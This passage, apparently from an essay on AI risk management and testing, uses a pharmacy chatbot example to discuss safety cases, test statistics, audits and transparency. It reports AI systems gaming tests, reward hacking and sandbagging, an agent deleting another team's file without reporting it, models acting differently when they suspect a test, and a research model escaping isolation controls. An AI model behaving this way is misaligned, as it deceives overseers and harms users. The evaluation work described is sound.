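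The first step is to define the system's intended use, which NIST places under "map". Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to consider both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The pharmacy chain might intend its chatbot for adults asking about their own common medicines, but it should still expect a son to ask about his mother without knowing she has kidney disease. A model developer cannot define every use of a general-purpose model, so the chain must do much of this work.

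The chain then has to list the hazards. The chatbot might miss a drug interaction, confuse medicines with similar names or ignore an illness the customer has mentioned. Under OpenAI's framework, staff do a similar exercise for its models by developing scenarios for how severe harm could happen. The framework's four categories are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. They don't include bad advice about painkillers, so a chain that relied on its developer's list would miss the most obvious danger in its own product.

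Each hazard needs someone responsible for it. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, examines in detail how Measure 8.1 of the code divides this work among four roles. Risk owners manage the risk themselves. Support and monitoring staff help them and check their work. Assurance staff tell the board or another independent body whether the arrangements are adequate, and the board oversees the whole process. Under Measure 8.2, the company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

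The code does not bind the pharmacy chain, but the chain could copy it. The head of online services could own the risk of dangerous answers, a senior pharmacist could monitor it, and internal auditors could report to the board. Naming a risk owner would achieve little if that person's bonus depended only on the number of questions answered. OpenAI's framework gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary. Its section on responsibility names companies and that board, but no individual risk owner, and refers readers to another OpenAI document for more detail.

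Next, before it sees any test results, the organisation should decide what results would be good enough for release. Article 9 provides for testing against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. The pharmacy chain could decide, for example, to offer the chatbot without a pharmacist's review only if dangerous answers are rarer than one in 6,250. A manager who saw a rate of one in 5,000 before setting the threshold might be tempted to accept that rate.

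OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers its most serious risks, sets release conditions of this kind. The company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, though what counts as sufficient is largely a matter of judgement. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place even during development. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, which is a sensible way to deal with uncertain tests.

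These steps cost less if a company takes them early. For this reason, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing the work before the final training run. A pharmacy chain may have little extra to build if it decides to use a table of known drug interactions at the design stage, but if it waits until after launch, it may have to replace a product its customers already use.

### Safety cases and the decision to release

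Someone then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and a safety case is one way to organise it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular operational context. A safety case has a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible, so the people who write it should expect challenges.

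For the pharmacy chain, the scope might be questions from adults about two common medicines, and the objective might be that no more than ten dangerous answers reach customers each year. The chain could argue that its software holds back nearly all high-risk questions and that the pharmacist catches most of the errors. It would need evidence for both claims. If it had tested the software but never measured how many errors the pharmacist missed, the gap would be easier to see than in a list of completed tests.

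Opacity weakens a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe. An engineer can often calculate the load a bridge will bear from the properties of steel, but a pharmacy chain has to infer how its chatbot will answer new questions from how it answered old ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The company also says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation well before release, as a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

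OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes how the company reviews models as access expands from research to use by its own staff and then to public release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Once the public can use it, the company relies more on the model's training, on filters that block dangerous requests and on investigations after the fact.

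The pharmacy chain could do something similar by letting its pharmacists use the chatbot at the counter for a few months before customers can. The chain would collect real questions and mistakes while a pharmacist read every answer.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Leadership decides on releases from which the company may profit, so the committee's independence is important. The process can end in a decision not to release a model, as reported in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

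OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that judgement. The pharmacy chain could write that its approval lapses if the developer changes the model, if the share of questions about blood thinners doubles or if a customer reports a serious injury. Staff would then know when to review the decision.

### After release

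Due care continues after release because the system and what people know about it can both change. The developer may update the model, and the chain's measured failure rate would then apply to the old version. Htin argues that developers should have a continuing duty to correct newly discovered faults, much as carmakers recall defective cars. A developer can often correct software remotely at far less cost than a recall, so under the Hand formula it has less excuse for delay.

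An update can also introduce new errors. The US Food and Drug Administration has guidance on plans in which manufacturers of medical devices that use AI describe future changes, how they will test them, and what risks the changes bring. The pharmacy chain could ask its developer for similar notice and repeat its own tests before accepting a new version.

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life. OpenAI says it will decide at least every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models, and sooner if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. Monitoring can require a lot of computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's safety monitoring during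 development at 20 per cent. Such concrete figures are unusual for AI precautions, and the losses that monitoring prevents are much harder to estimate.

If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the organisation must be able to correct or withdraw the system. NIST's framework covers this under "manage", and Article 20 of the AI Act will require providers to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules. If most of the dangerous answers involved blood thinners, the pharmacy chain could send those questions to a pharmacist the same day and let the chatbot continue with the rest. A chain that has not planned for this may find that nobody has the authority or the technical means to do it.

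### Safety or paperwork

Critics can argue that companies may fulfil such duties on paper without making their systems safe. A company could define a chatbot's intended use, list every hazard and appoint risk owners, then release it even though it is dangerous. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted while companies followed the formal procedures.

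OpenAI's experience gives this objection some support. Two months after it published its Frontier Governance Framework, one of its research models escaped the company's isolation controls during a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. But OpenAI responded by strengthening its requirements for training, testing and release, and it later halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after another incident.

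Some proposals would make the problem worse. Htin would presume a developer negligent after an unexplained injury unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised standard such as NIST's. This would help injured people, who rarely have the developer's records, but it would also encourage companies to collect documents for their defence. NIST's framework sets no limit on how many dangerous answers about medicines are acceptable, so a developer could follow every step and still choose a bad threshold.

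Kierans and colleagues reply that good governance documents can do more than satisfy an inspector. They cite a study of nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that such documents could reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. That gives companies a reason to write the documents, but it does not show that they prevent accidents. The practices themselves offer better support, because a release threshold can stop a launch and people can ask a named risk owner why a complaint went unanswered. A hazard list probably adds little if it cannot change any decision.

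Courts can also look beyond the documents to the system itself. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes treating a system's safety architecture as evidence of how careful its makers were. For example, a pharmacy chatbot that asks customers to confirm the names of their medicines before it answers is better evidence of care than a policy that recommends this check.

### The risk that remains

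Even genuine care does not prevent every injury. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The same question arises at the pharmacy, where no agent has gone rogue. After the pharmacist's review, ten dangerous answers still reach customers each year and injure one person on average. If that person is the mother, she may receive no compensation, because the chain took every precaution it owed her.

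The more reliable chatbot gives one dangerous answer in 10,000, and at that rate the chain has no duty to carry out the original review. If no cheaper precaution is available, all 20 dangerous answers reach customers and injure two people a year. That is twice as many injuries without negligence as with the less reliable chatbot, even though this one is twice as safe.

The chatbot's risk differs from the risk society accepts from careful drivers, which defenders of negligence can cite as similar. Most people who face the risk from drivers also benefit from driving, and many impose the same risk on others. The mother never used the chatbot, and the chain saves money on every question the chatbot answers. Strict liability would make a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company had been careful. If the chain carries out the review, compensating the one person still injured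 each year would cost it 25 cents per question.

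## How expected behaviour is turned into tests

The pharmacy chain needs to test its chatbot before it can do these calculations, but "give safe advice" is too vague to test. Two careful employees could read the same thousand answers and count different numbers of failures. The chain first has to restate the goal as a claim that test results could contradict.

### From a wish to a claim

Turning expected behaviour into tests could take seven steps. One is to choose what software engineers call a test oracle, meaning whatever determines whether an output counts as right or wrong.

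| Step | The pharmacy chain's version |
|---|---|
| Written rule | Never tell a customer that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe |
| Observable condition | An answer fails if it approves a pair that the chain's interaction table lists as dangerous |
| Population of inputs | All questions about combining medicines that customers type into the website |
| Test oracle | A pharmacist who compares each answer with the table |
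| Count of failures | Failed answers in a random sample of those questions |
| Statistical bound | The highest failure rate that the count has not ruled out |
| Release threshold | No launch without a pharmacist's review unless the bound is 1 in 6,250 or lower |

The observable condition is difficult to write. A chatbot that replied "ask your pharmacist" to every question would never fail, but it would be useless. The chain therefore needs a second rule, perhaps that the chatbot must directly answer at least 90 per cent of questions about harmless combinations. It also has to decide how to mark half-approvals. If the chatbot tells the son that the two medicines are "usually fine, but look out for bruising", one pharmacist might pass the answer and another might fail it. Unless the chain settles this beforehand, its failure rate will depend on who does the marking.

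The source of the test questions matters just as much. Staff who invent questions tend to spell the medicines correctly and mention the relevant illnesses, whereas customers misspell names, forget to mention kidney disease and ask on behalf of relatives. Even questions from a trial at the counter would differ a little from those customers type themselves, because pharmacists would have typed them.

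### Firm rules and judgement

Developers also write behaviour specifications, which state what a system should and should not do. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The new version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version keeps firm safety boundaries but drops most of the detailed guidance on style. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can add their own instructions within those boundaries, so the pharmacy chain could add its rule about dangerous combinations.

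Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) describes two broad ways to guide a model, by giving it clear rules and decision procedures or by cultivating good judgement and values. Anthropic mostly chose judgement and kept firm rules for a few high-stakes matters, though it acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify.

In the pharmacy case, a pharmacist can check an answer against the interaction table in a minute, and a second pharmacist will nearly always agree. But OpenAI's value of care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected, and two pharmacists asked whether an answer showed enough care might disagree about one answer in 100. The chain is looking for failures rarer than one in 6,250, so the disagreements would outnumber the failures by about 60 to one. More testing would not fix this, because the pharmacists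 would be applying different standards.

Without a specific rule, it is also harder for an injured person to show that the system misbehaved. The mother's lawyers could show that the chatbot broke a rule against approving dangerous combinations. But if the specification asked only for good judgement, the chain could reply that the chatbot had weighed the son's question sensibly on the facts he gave.

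But a rule can be easy to test and still be bad. Suppose the chain told its chatbot to send every question about blood thinners to the counter and say nothing else. If the son wrote at two in the morning that his mother had taken both medicines and was vomiting blood, the chatbot would tell him to speak to a pharmacist, though none would be in until nine. That answer would pass the test, but a model with some judgement would have told him to call an ambulance.

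In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Shany notes that many parts of Anthropic's document contain broad principles instead of clear-cut rules. But he also finds much that is concrete, including definitions, worked examples, ranked priorities and hard constraints. Testers can use all of these, especially the ranking, because they can write questions in which two priorities conflict and see which one the model follows.

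Worked examples are useful only if they are difficult enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples do not show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. A test made from such examples would not show how a system behaves in hard cases either. Almost any chatbot will warn a customer who proposes to take ten times the normal dose of a medicine. It is harder to answer someone whose doctor has knowingly prescribed two medicines that interact, and who is now afraid to take either.

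OpenAI has tried to test its specification directly. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which is about an earlier version, describes a set of test prompts for each principle, written with help from models and reviewed by experts. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some of its commitments go beyond behaviour that can be measured directly. Honesty is probably an example, because a tester can check whether a statement about two medicines is true but cannot easily check whether the model was as sure of it as it sounded.

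The pharmacy chain can use different approaches for different errors. It can set firm rules for the few errors that put people in hospital and count those errors strictly. For the rest, a panel of pharmacists can mark a smaller sample, and the chain can report how often the pharmacists disagreed.

### The oracle problem

Testing a calculator is easy because the tester can work out the right answer another way. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs for which this is impossible or impractical. Engineers now call this the oracle problem. The problem is severe for language models because a question about medicines can have hundreds of acceptable answers in different words, and hundreds of unacceptable ones that look much like them.

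The most trustworthy oracle is usually an expert, but experts are expensive. If a pharmacist charged the chain 30 euros per answer, as in its yearly review, marking 30,000 test answers would cost 900,000 euros. Experts can also be wrong, and a tired pharmacist who marks 200 answers in an afternoon will miss some errors.

Many developers use another language model to grade the tests. These graders are cheap to run and can be good at spotting failures, but they also raise false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which GPT-5 reviewed records of AI agents' work and caught about 98 per cent of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to satisfy whatever scores it. There were about three false alarms for every two real catches. Models detected deliberate underperformance only 71 to 81 per cent of the time, and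 those examples were all artificial.

False alarms become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. At the chatbot's actual rate of one in 5,000, a sample of 30,000 answers would contain about six dangerous ones. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of safe answers would add about 300 false alarms. This is still manageable if a pharmacist reads only the flagged answers, which would cost about 9,000 euros, compared with 900,000 to read them all. But the pharmacist would never see the dangerous answers that the grader missed.

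The chain can estimate how many dangerous answers the grader misses by planting answers it knows are dangerous and counting how many the grader flags. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones. Using the same model as both chatbot and grader may also be a mistake. If the model has wrongly learned that a certain painkiller is safe to take with blood thinners, it will give that answer and then approve it.

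Asking a model whether it did anything wrong is not a reliable test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

### Tests that need no right answer

Metamorphic testing avoids the oracle problem by comparing a system's answers with each other. The computer scientist T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 1998. The tester changes an input in a way that should leave the answer unchanged, or should change it in a known direction. For example, sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so if a program gives different results for the two, the tester knows it has a bug without knowing the correct value of either.

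The pharmacy chain could replace a medicine's brand name with its generic name. If the chatbot warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a common blood thinner, but approves Advil with Coumadin, at least one answer must be wrong, because these are brand names for the same two medicines. Other changes could include:

- naming the two medicines in the opposite order
- asking about "my mother" instead of "me", with the same age and illnesses
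- adding that a friend who is a nurse thinks the combination is fine
- adding that the patient has kidney disease, which should never make the answer less cautious

A program can generate thousands of such pairs overnight, and a pharmacist needs to look at a pair only if its answers differ. Karvonen and colleagues did much the same when they renamed a function's inputs. The change should have made no difference, but it nearly eliminated an error.

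Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues popularised this kind of test for language software in 2020 with a method called CheckList. One of their examples tested software that classifies messages to airlines as positive or negative. Changing the city in a message should not change the result. In a trial, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

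A chatbot can pass this test while being consistently wrong, for example by approving the dangerous combination under both brand and generic names. The tester must also be sure that the change shouldn't affect the correct answer. In the United States, Flomax is a medicine for an enlarged prostate, but in Italy the name has been used for an anti-inflammatory. A chain with shops in both countries could record a failure when the chatbot had given two correct answers.

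Metamorphic tests are therefore better at finding errors than at measuring how common they are. A chain that found 50 mismatched pairs would know that it had work to do, but it would still need a random sample and an oracle to estimate the rate of dangerous answers per 5,000 customers.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the chain tests n randomly chosen questions and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the chain needs to know how far above. If the chatbot fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the probability of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. When p is small,

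(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The chain needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, and 18,750 for its own threshold of one in 6,250.

If the test does find failures, the bound rises quickly:

| Failures in 30,000 tests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Tests needed to rule out 1 in 10,000 with that many failures |
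|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 6,300 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,800 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,900 | 77,500 |

Three failures in 30,000 tests suggest a failure rate of one in 10,000, which is well within the chain's threshold, but the upper bound on that rate is about one in 3,900, which exceeds the threshold. The chain has therefore not shown that the chatbot is safe enough, as a customer would want it to, even if a manager might think it unfair to reject the chatbot on these figures.

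The calculation assumes that the oracle never misses a failure. If a grader catches only 80 per cent of failures, the chain detects them at a rate of 0.8p, so n clean tests show only that 0.8p is below 3/n. With 30,000 clean tests, the bound on p weakens from one in 10,000 to one in 8,000, and restoring it would take 37,500. The 80 per cent is itself an estimate, and if it came from 100 planted errors, the true figure could easily be 72 per cent, which would weaken the bound to about one in 7,200.

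A strict test also rejects many good chatbots. The more reliable chatbot, with one dangerous answer in 10,000, would have only about a 15 per cent chance of passing all 18,750 tests. To give it an 80 per cent chance while rejecting chatbots that fail more than once in 6,250 answers, the chain would have to allow some failures and run well over 200,000 tests, which is more than a year's worth of customers' questions.

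If the chatbot fails, the chain may be tempted to test it again. The chatbot, which fails once in 5,000 answers, has a 2.4 per cent chance of getting through 18,750 tests without a failure. If the chain reworded the chatbot's instructions 20 times without making it any safer, and repeated all 18,750 tests after each change, it would have a 38 per cent chance of at least one clean result. The chain should therefore decide on the number of tests in advance and record every one it runs.

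Marking the answers is also expensive. At 30 euros per answer, a pharmacist would charge 562,500 euros to mark 18,750 answers, nearly as much as five years of the review that the chain hoped to avoid. Under the Hand formula, keeping the pharmacist's review would be cheaper.

The chain can reduce the cost by concentrating its tests on questions that involve high-risk medicines, which make up about 4,000 of its 200,000 questions a year. If every dangerous answer came from this group, an overall rate of one in 6,250 would mean 32 dangerous answers a year, or one in 125 high-risk questions. The chain could rule out anything higher with 375 clean tests, at a cost of 11,250 euros. But this assumes that the other 196,000 questions get safe answers. To rule out more than ten dangerous answers a year among those, the chain would need another 58,800 clean tests, which it could probably afford only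 with a model as the grader.

The tests must be independent of one another. Asking a system 30 questions a thousand times each produces 30,000 answers but very little information about how it would answer any other question. For the same reason, several thousand variations on one question about aspirin should not count as several thousand tests.

### Comparing models by behaviour alone

Outsiders can use tests like these to compare rival products without seeing inside the models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its measures is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, reported for each of 20 models and averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train their models on them, even by accident.

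*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A tester can see both the deletion and the failure to report it in the record of the agent's actions, without knowing the agent's reasons.

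| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The largest differences are far too big to be due to chance. The smaller ones are less certain because there are only 25 scenarios. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be almost twice the published figure or less than a third of it.

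The AI Security Institute made a similar comparison, running each model 475 times on tests of hacking skill. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 per cent. With samples of this size, chance alone can easily produce a gap of four percentage points between two models that cheat equally often, so these results do not show that GPT-5.5 cheats less than GPT-5.4. They do suggest that Claude 4.7 Opus cheats less than GPT-5.4.

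A pharmacy chain choosing a model could use Gray Swan's table as a reason to ask questions, but not as an estimate of its own risk, because none of the published rates measures bad advice about medicines. The rankings also change with the hazard, so a buyer looking for the safest model would have to specify which hazards it should be safe against. For example, Faisal writes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

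### When a good score misleads

A test result applies to the population its questions came from. Suppose 150,000 of the chain's yearly questions are from people asking about their own medicines, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 15 of them. The other 50,000 are about relatives, whose illnesses the customer may not know, and 25 of those get a dangerous answer, which brings the total to the usual 40. If the chain tested only questions that people ask about themselves, it would find a rate of about one in 10,000, conclude that the chatbot was well within its threshold and drop the pharmacist's review. The rate across all questions would still be one in 5,000, and most of the dangerous answers would be about people like the mother.

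A result can also go out of date when the developer updates the model or the chain changes its instructions.

A harder problem is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which can make the results misleading. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. In November 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Models can also suspect a test without saying so, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6.

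A model that suspects it is being tested may still misunderstand the test. Forkast reports that in an assessment by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the test was measuring and usually guessed wrong. This is only mildly reassuring, because the testers still did not see how the model would treat an ordinary user.

The 3/n rule cannot correct for this. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, 30,000 clean results are good evidence about its behaviour in tests but much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. This is probably less of a problem for the pharmacy chain than for a company testing agents for sabotage, because questions copied from real customers look ordinary and a wrong answer about painkillers is usually a mistake rather than deliberate. The chain can check whether its test was realistic by marking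 a random sample of live answers after launch. If the live failure rate is much higher than the test rate, the test was unrealistic in some way, even if the cause is unclear.

A company that measures one agent at a time could badly underestimate how often a team of them would cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent followed. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A company also could not treat the 256 agents as 256 independent tests, since one early cheat could affect many of the results.

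Vaid also found that when agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before there was anyone to copy. Making a specification easy to test carries a similar risk, because the observable condition only stands in for what the organisation wants, and a capable system may learn to satisfy the condition alone. For example, a chatbot trained to avoid failing answers might learn to phrase its approvals so vaguely that the grader passes them.

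### What a proof can cover

Even extensive testing leaves some inputs untried. Formal verification aims to remove the resulting uncertainty. Engineers state a property mathematically, and a computer checks a proof that the program has it for every input the statement covers. This work used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

AI has made formal verification much faster. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic described the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. One proof covers a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip. It shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error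 on any input up to a set size, provided the programs do only one thing at a time.

This proof is a much stronger result than 30,000 clean tests because it holds for every input of the permitted size. It does not establish that the library is safe in general, since it covers only memory errors, inputs up to a certain size and programs of a certain kind. A program could meet all these conditions and still calculate the wrong result.

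People still have to decide what to prove. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes an earlier project that translated material from one proof language, Rocq, into another, Lean. Engineers defined once what counts as a correct translation, and a computer could then check any number of translations with no extra human effort. This worked because statements in Rocq have exact meanings, so a computer can check whether a translation means the same as the original.

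Nobody can define "safe advice about medicines" in that way. A proof would need a mathematical description of every sentence a customer might type, what each one implies about the patient, and which replies a worried reader would take as approval. Whether a combination of medicines is dangerous depends on the patient's body and on medical knowledge that may change next year, and mathematics cannot determine either. A developer that understood every weight in its model would still not know exactly what to prove about them.

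Parts of the system are easier to check. If the chatbot looks up interactions in a table, as Rudin's argument suggests, the chain could ask for a proof that the surrounding software never displays an approval for a pair the table lists as dangerous. It might not need a proof, because a table of 1,000 medicines contains 499,500 pairs and a computer could test them all in minutes. The chain would still need pharmacists to keep the table correct, and ordinary tests to learn how often the model mistakes one medicine for another.

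## What outsiders need in order to check a developer's claims

The pharmacy chain can run most of these tests itself, but a regulator or the mother's lawyers would then have to rely on the chain's own account of the results. An expert could inspect the chatbot on behalf of customers, who cannot do so themselves, if the companies let the expert see enough.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access for auditors. With black-box access, an auditor can only ask the system questions and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers documents and other information about how the developer trained, tested and released the system.

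| Access | What it lets an auditor do | A question it could answer at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Run tests and try to provoke bad answers | How often does the chatbot approve a dangerous combination? |
| Internal states and weights | Trace internal activity, search for failures more efficiently, retrain the model | Which unusual wordings make it fail? |
| Documents about training and testing | Check data, methods, code and earlier test results | Had anyone tested questions about relatives, and what did managers know at launch? |

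There are also "grey-box" arrangements, in which the auditor sees some internal information, such as how likely the model was to choose different words.

Casper and colleagues noted that outside audits of the leading closed models had mostly been black-box, which they compared to judging a program without reading its code. One weakness of such audits is that the auditor cannot test the parts of a system separately. Suppose the pharmacy chain had added a filter that blocks any approval containing the word "warfarin". The chatbot would pass every test that used that name, but the model behind the filter might still approve the same medicine under a brand name. An auditor who could switch off the filter would find the fault quickly.

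*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which produces evidence about the actual system, carries fewer risks than stronger access and works for any kind of model. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice is too strong. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and a company could give the auditor a different version from the one its customers use.

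White-box work has become more useful since 2024, but developers still control who can do it on closed models. In any case, documents would probably help the mother more than weights. An auditor might spend months studying the weights without learning why the model approved the painkiller, while one email could show that the chain had known about the error since spring.

### System cards and transparency scores

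Developers publish some of this information in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Few customers will read one, but an expert can read it for them. The pharmacy chain's pharmacists could look for tests of medical advice, and a statistician could check whether the developer ran enough tests to support its conclusions. The card would not cover the chain's own instructions or interaction table, so the chain would need to document those itself.

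A developer also decides what goes into its system card. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators: 34 about the data, computing power and other resources behind a company's main model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use it and what the company does afterwards. They asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six that did not.

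Companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, even though both release their models' weights, so publishing weights does not guarantee that a company will explain how it made them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one.

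The average had been 58 in 2024, but part of the fall comes from stricter criteria. Companies also became less cooperative. Only 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 per cent. Some withdrew information, including AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power and energy used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The total is a poor measure of safety for a buyer, because disclosing how much water training consumed counts as much as disclosing a risk evaluation. The findings on evaluations are more useful to the pharmacy chain. Most companies published results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If the questions were in the training data, the model may be reproducing memorized answers.

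### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried to make disclosure compulsory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often people of different races and sexes get through. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The "impact ratio" for women is

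0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

American regulators use a ratio of 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb threshold, and a lower one may be evidence of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each site, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

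The rest did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these, and two companies could use identical software while only one of them needed an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check this, so the researchers could count employers that complied but not employers that failed to, a result they call "null compliance".

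Employers also had a reason not to publish bad audits. The maximum fine was about $547,500 a year, but a bad audit would be useful evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost much more. Auditors said in interviews that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but they would expect this pattern if employers were.

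Gerchick and colleagues found only 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Many of the audits left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants had not given their sex and none had advanced. If all 20 were women, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. Some employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and the city kept no central collection.

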